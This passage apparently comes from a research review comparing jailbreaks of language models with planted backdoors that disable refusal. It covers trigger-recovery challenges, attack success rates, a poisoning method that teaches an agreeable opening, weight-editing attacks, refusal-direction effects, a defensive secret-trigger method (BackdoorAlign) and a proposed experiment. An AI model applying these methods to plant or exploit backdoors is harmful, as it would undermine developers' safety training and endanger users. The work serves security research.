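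An earlier contest showed that the two kinds of string can be hard to tell apart. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) analyses the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, whose organisers trained a model to produce 100 particular outputs, each after any of ten triggers. Entrants knew the outputs and had to recover the triggers. Strings that forced the right output were much easier to find than the planted triggers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best methods scored about 0.16 for similarity to the real triggers. Random sentences scored 0.14, according to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which suggests, without testing it, that the gap widens in larger models.

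Maloyan and colleagues call the extra strings "unintended triggers". An auditor who finds a string that produces the suspicious behaviour may not have found the backdoor, and removing that string's effect may leave the planted trigger working. However, the triggers they studied forced fixed outputs. A trigger that disables refusal might be easier or harder to recover.

The advantage of planted triggers over jailbreaks in reliability is also less clear in chat models than in classifiers. *Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes* (Chen, Zhang and Pei, 2025) compared attacks on Llama-2-7B using three sets of harmful prompts. AutoDAN, an automated search for jailbreak prompts, succeeded on 64 to 84 per cent of the prompts, depending on the set. A trigger planted by editing the weights succeeded on 69 to 75 per cent, and one planted by poisoning human feedback succeeded on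 89 to 90 per cent. But fewer than 1 per cent of the answers from the model trained on poisoned feedback were longer than one sentence, so few can have contained much useful detail.

### Point by point

The table compares jailbreaks with backdoors that disable refusal.

| | Jailbreak | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Often only a chat window, though gradient searches need weights | Training data, human feedback or the weights |
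| Timing | Once the model is in use | Before the victim uses the model, and again to supply the trigger |
| Cost | $58 in queries for a weakly defended model, over $14,200 for the best defended, if random search works at all | A weight edit can take minutes; 250 documents can plant gibberish, but disabling refusal may take more |
| Secrecy | Anyone may discover the weakness | Only the attacker knows the trigger, and ordinary tests miss it |
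| Reach | From a single request to nearly all | Usually harmful requests in general |
| Transfer | Sometimes to other models, especially similar ones | To copies of the poisoned model, and perhaps to others trained on the same data |
| Persistence | Until the developer changes the model or its filters | Until further training erases it, which may not happen |
| Repair | Extend safety training, or screen prompts and answers | Break the link between an unknown trigger and its effect, or go back to a clean model |

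Jailbreaks and backdoors differ less in persistence than some papers suggest. *bi-GRPO* (2025) describes jailbreaks, in contrast to backdoors, as often needing adjustment for each prompt and not lasting from one session to the next. That is true of a jailbreak written for a single request, but an attacker can reuse a universal jailbreak in every session. A backdoor attacker also has to supply the trigger each time. In both cases the weakness stays in the model until someone repairs it.

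Jailbreaks and backdoors differ much more in how they can be repaired. A developer who discovers poisoned data can discard the model and train a new one without that data. Retraining on clean data doesn't fix a jailbreak, because the weakness came from training on clean data. But a developer who has seen a jailbreak can train the model to refuse it, while a backdoor's trigger may stay unknown until the attacker uses it. Even after someone has found a backdoor, Reese and colleagues regard removing it completely as an unsolved problem, because defenders can't be certain that nothing remains.

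### Backdoors that use the routes of jailbreaks

Kong and colleagues took the idea for their backdoor from jailbreaks that make a model begin by agreeing. Their poisoned data contained only harmless questions and answers, which taught the model to begin with an agreeable opening when it saw a trigger. When a harmful request contained the trigger, the model wrote the opening and continued with a harmful answer, as it might after a prefill. The attack succeeded on 87 per cent of requests to Llama-3-8B and 85 per cent of those to Qwen-2.5-7B, even after a safety filter had screened the training data. Without the trigger, the rates were 4 and 2 per cent.

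This is good evidence that a backdoor can work in the same way as a prefill. The poisoned data contained no harmful answers to imitate, so the harmful content had to come from what the model already knew. However, in tests without the filter, a short agreeable opening gave success rates of only 6 to 17 per cent on these two models, which often went back to refusing. A longer opening raised the rate to 79 per cent on both.

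The same experiments suggest that a jailbreak string and a backdoor trigger can differ only in strength. Kong and colleagues used a gradient search to find a trigger that encouraged the agreeable opening even before poisoning. Strings found this way worked as jailbreaks on unpoisoned models, but less often than the optimised trigger did after poisoning. Poisoning with a random trigger was also less effective than poisoning with the optimised one.

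Chen and colleagues edited a model's weights to shift its attention, linking the trigger to a range of openings that agree to the request. In an example prompt, stronger versions of the edit increased the model's attention to the trigger. When the attention was too weak, the model sometimes agreed and then refused. This resembles the hijacking that Ben-Tov and colleagues found with optimised suffixes, but Chen and colleagues' evidence is much weaker because they only measured attention alongside the attack's success. Ben-Tov and colleagues suppressed the attention, and most of the attacks then failed.

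Both backdoors resemble jailbreaks because their designers built them that way. A backdoor can use an agreeable opening, but it doesn't need one. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) describes a backdoor whose trigger makes the model begin with a refusal, as a safe model would, and only later give the harmful answer. The attack succeeded 96.5 per cent of the time on average and remained effective against every defence in the study.

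### A common effect on refusal

The refusal direction is another possible link between jailbreaks and backdoors. Zhang and colleagues studied a trigger in the model's own earlier answer, so the user's final question was identical with and without it. The trigger consistently lowered the refusal signal at the end of that question. Arditi and colleagues had seen a similar drop with an optimised suffix. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) likens such a suffix to removing the refusal direction from the model.

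The similarity suggests a shared mechanism, but it comes from separate studies of different models. A model that is about to comply will usually have a weak refusal signal, whatever led it to comply. Jailbreaks and backdoors may therefore weaken the signal through different processes.

Jailbreaks don't all have this effect either. When Chua and colleagues measured PAIR, the refusal signal stayed active while the model complied. Similarly, in a case study in *NeuroBreak* (2025), an expert using the paper's tool for studying jailbreaks inside a model concluded that some families of attack fail through a common pathway and that rewritten instructions take another. This is one expert's interpretation, so it is weaker evidence than the PAIR measurements.

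Backdoors vary too. The features that Mahmoud and colleagues found in several backdoors had less influence on one planted by editing weights, and the Gaperon triggers that Lasnier and colleagues and Kulumba and colleagues studied only switch the model's language. It therefore makes more sense to compare how a particular jailbreak and a particular backdoor work than to compare the two classes.

### A secret trigger that keeps a model safe

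A backdoor can also make a model refuse. *BackdoorAlign* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) used one to protect companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. A customer can remove most of a model's safety by uploading a small set of harmful examples. The company could mix in examples of refusal, but a few are often not enough.

Wang and colleagues added a secret string of random tokens to the company's safety examples. During training, the model learned to associate the string with refusing harmful requests. The company then placed the string before every conversation, where customers couldn't see it. In the earlier notation, with *θ*′ for the weights after the customer's training and *k* for the secret string, *F*(*x*; *θ*′) complies while *F*(*k* + *x*; *θ*′) refuses.

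The table shows how often each model failed to refuse a harmful request. The customer's data consisted of 100 harmful examples, and the company added 11 safety examples.

| Model | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Before the customer's training | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| After it, with no defence | 94.9% | 75.6% |
| With 11 ordinary safety examples | 34.9% | 60.0% |
| With the same examples and the secret string | 3.6% | 14.9% |

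The comparison between the last two rows is fair because both used the same number of safety examples. Any answer without a standard refusal phrase counts as a failure in these figures, but GPT-4's harmfulness ratings gave the same ranking.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the customer's harmful examples may even strengthen the defence, because they show the model complying when the trigger string is absent. If so, the attack helps the model learn the trigger by providing contrasting examples.

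BackdoorAlign shows that a trigger can switch refusal on as well as off. The model is still unsafe without the trigger, so the defence works only while the company running the model controls every input. With the trigger, Llama-2 is about as safe as it was originally, and other studies had already jailbroken the original model.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have compared the inner workings of a jailbreak and a refusal-disabling backdoor in the same model. The models from the 2024 competition would be a good place to start, because Rando and colleagues released them publicly and one of them responds to both a planted trigger and a stronger, unrelated suffix.

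Researchers could give that model the same harmful requests in four forms: alone, with the trigger, with the suffix, and with a random string of similar length. They could measure the harm and refusal signals, how strongly each string hijacks attention, and which attention heads carry its effect. They should also try the suffix on a model that had the same training but no poisoning. If the suffix failed on that model, the poisoning probably created the weakness.

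Overlap between heads would not be enough to show that the trigger and the suffix share a mechanism, since any two attacks that end in compliance may involve some of the same late components. A better test would remove the heads that matter for one attack and measure the effect on the other. Suppose removing the trigger's heads cut the trigger's success rate from 90 to 10 per cent but the suffix's only from 60 to 55. The two attacks would then work mostly through different heads. If removing those heads instead stopped both attacks, and removing equally important heads elsewhere did not, that would be strong evidence for a shared mechanism. Researchers should also run the test in reverse, because a suffix might depend on the trigger's heads without the trigger depending on the suffix's.

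Producing a behaviour by adding a signal does not show that an attack relies on that signal. Mahmoud and colleagues built a direction from yes-or-no questions about misbehaviour, without reference to any trigger. Adding it on ordinary prompts produced one backdoor's unsafe advice 99 per cent of the time, but suppressing it when the trigger was present reduced that advice by only 38 per cent. A model may be able to produce the same behaviour in many ways, so the experiment has to test which one each attack uses.

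Researchers could also use the same models to test repairs. If training a model to ignore the trigger left the suffix just as effective, the two weaknesses would be separate for practical purposes, even if they shared some attention heads.

### Jailbreaks without a trigger

Many jailbreaks depend on what the words mean in context. They contain nothing that resembles a trigger, so there is no fixed string to find or remove. An attacker may claim to own a network, tell a story or lead up to a request over several turns, changing the wording each time. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* groups many such attacks under "model psychology".

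Backdoor triggers can also be broad, such as a style of writing, a subject or a name that occurs naturally. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov define a trigger as any feature of an input that a yes-or-no test can detect. One could write a similar test for jailbreaks that returns "yes" for every prompt that makes the model comply.

But that test would only list the model's failures. A poisoner chooses the rule for what triggers the backdoor before training, and anyone who learns that rule can predict which new inputs will work. Someone who knows that a kind of persuasion worked once can predict much less, because its effect depends heavily on the wording, as Meincke and colleagues found. If every influence on a model's answer counted as a trigger, the word would no longer distinguish a backdoor from ordinary sensitivity to context.

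Jailbreaks written in ordinary language also need a different fix from backdoors. A company that discovers a backdoor's secret string can usually block it with little effect on honest users, who have little reason to type it. Blocking claims of ownership or requests for fiction would turn away many honest users, and attackers could choose other words.

Attacks that depend more on form than meaning fall between these extremes. Forged reasoning lost most of its effect when Ye and colleagues put the same argument into ordinary prose, so its style acts somewhat like a backdoor trigger. Many-shot jailbreaking fits the comparison less well because it seems to depend on the model's general ability to learn from context, whereas a backdoor depends on a planted association that a developer can try to remove without harming anything useful.
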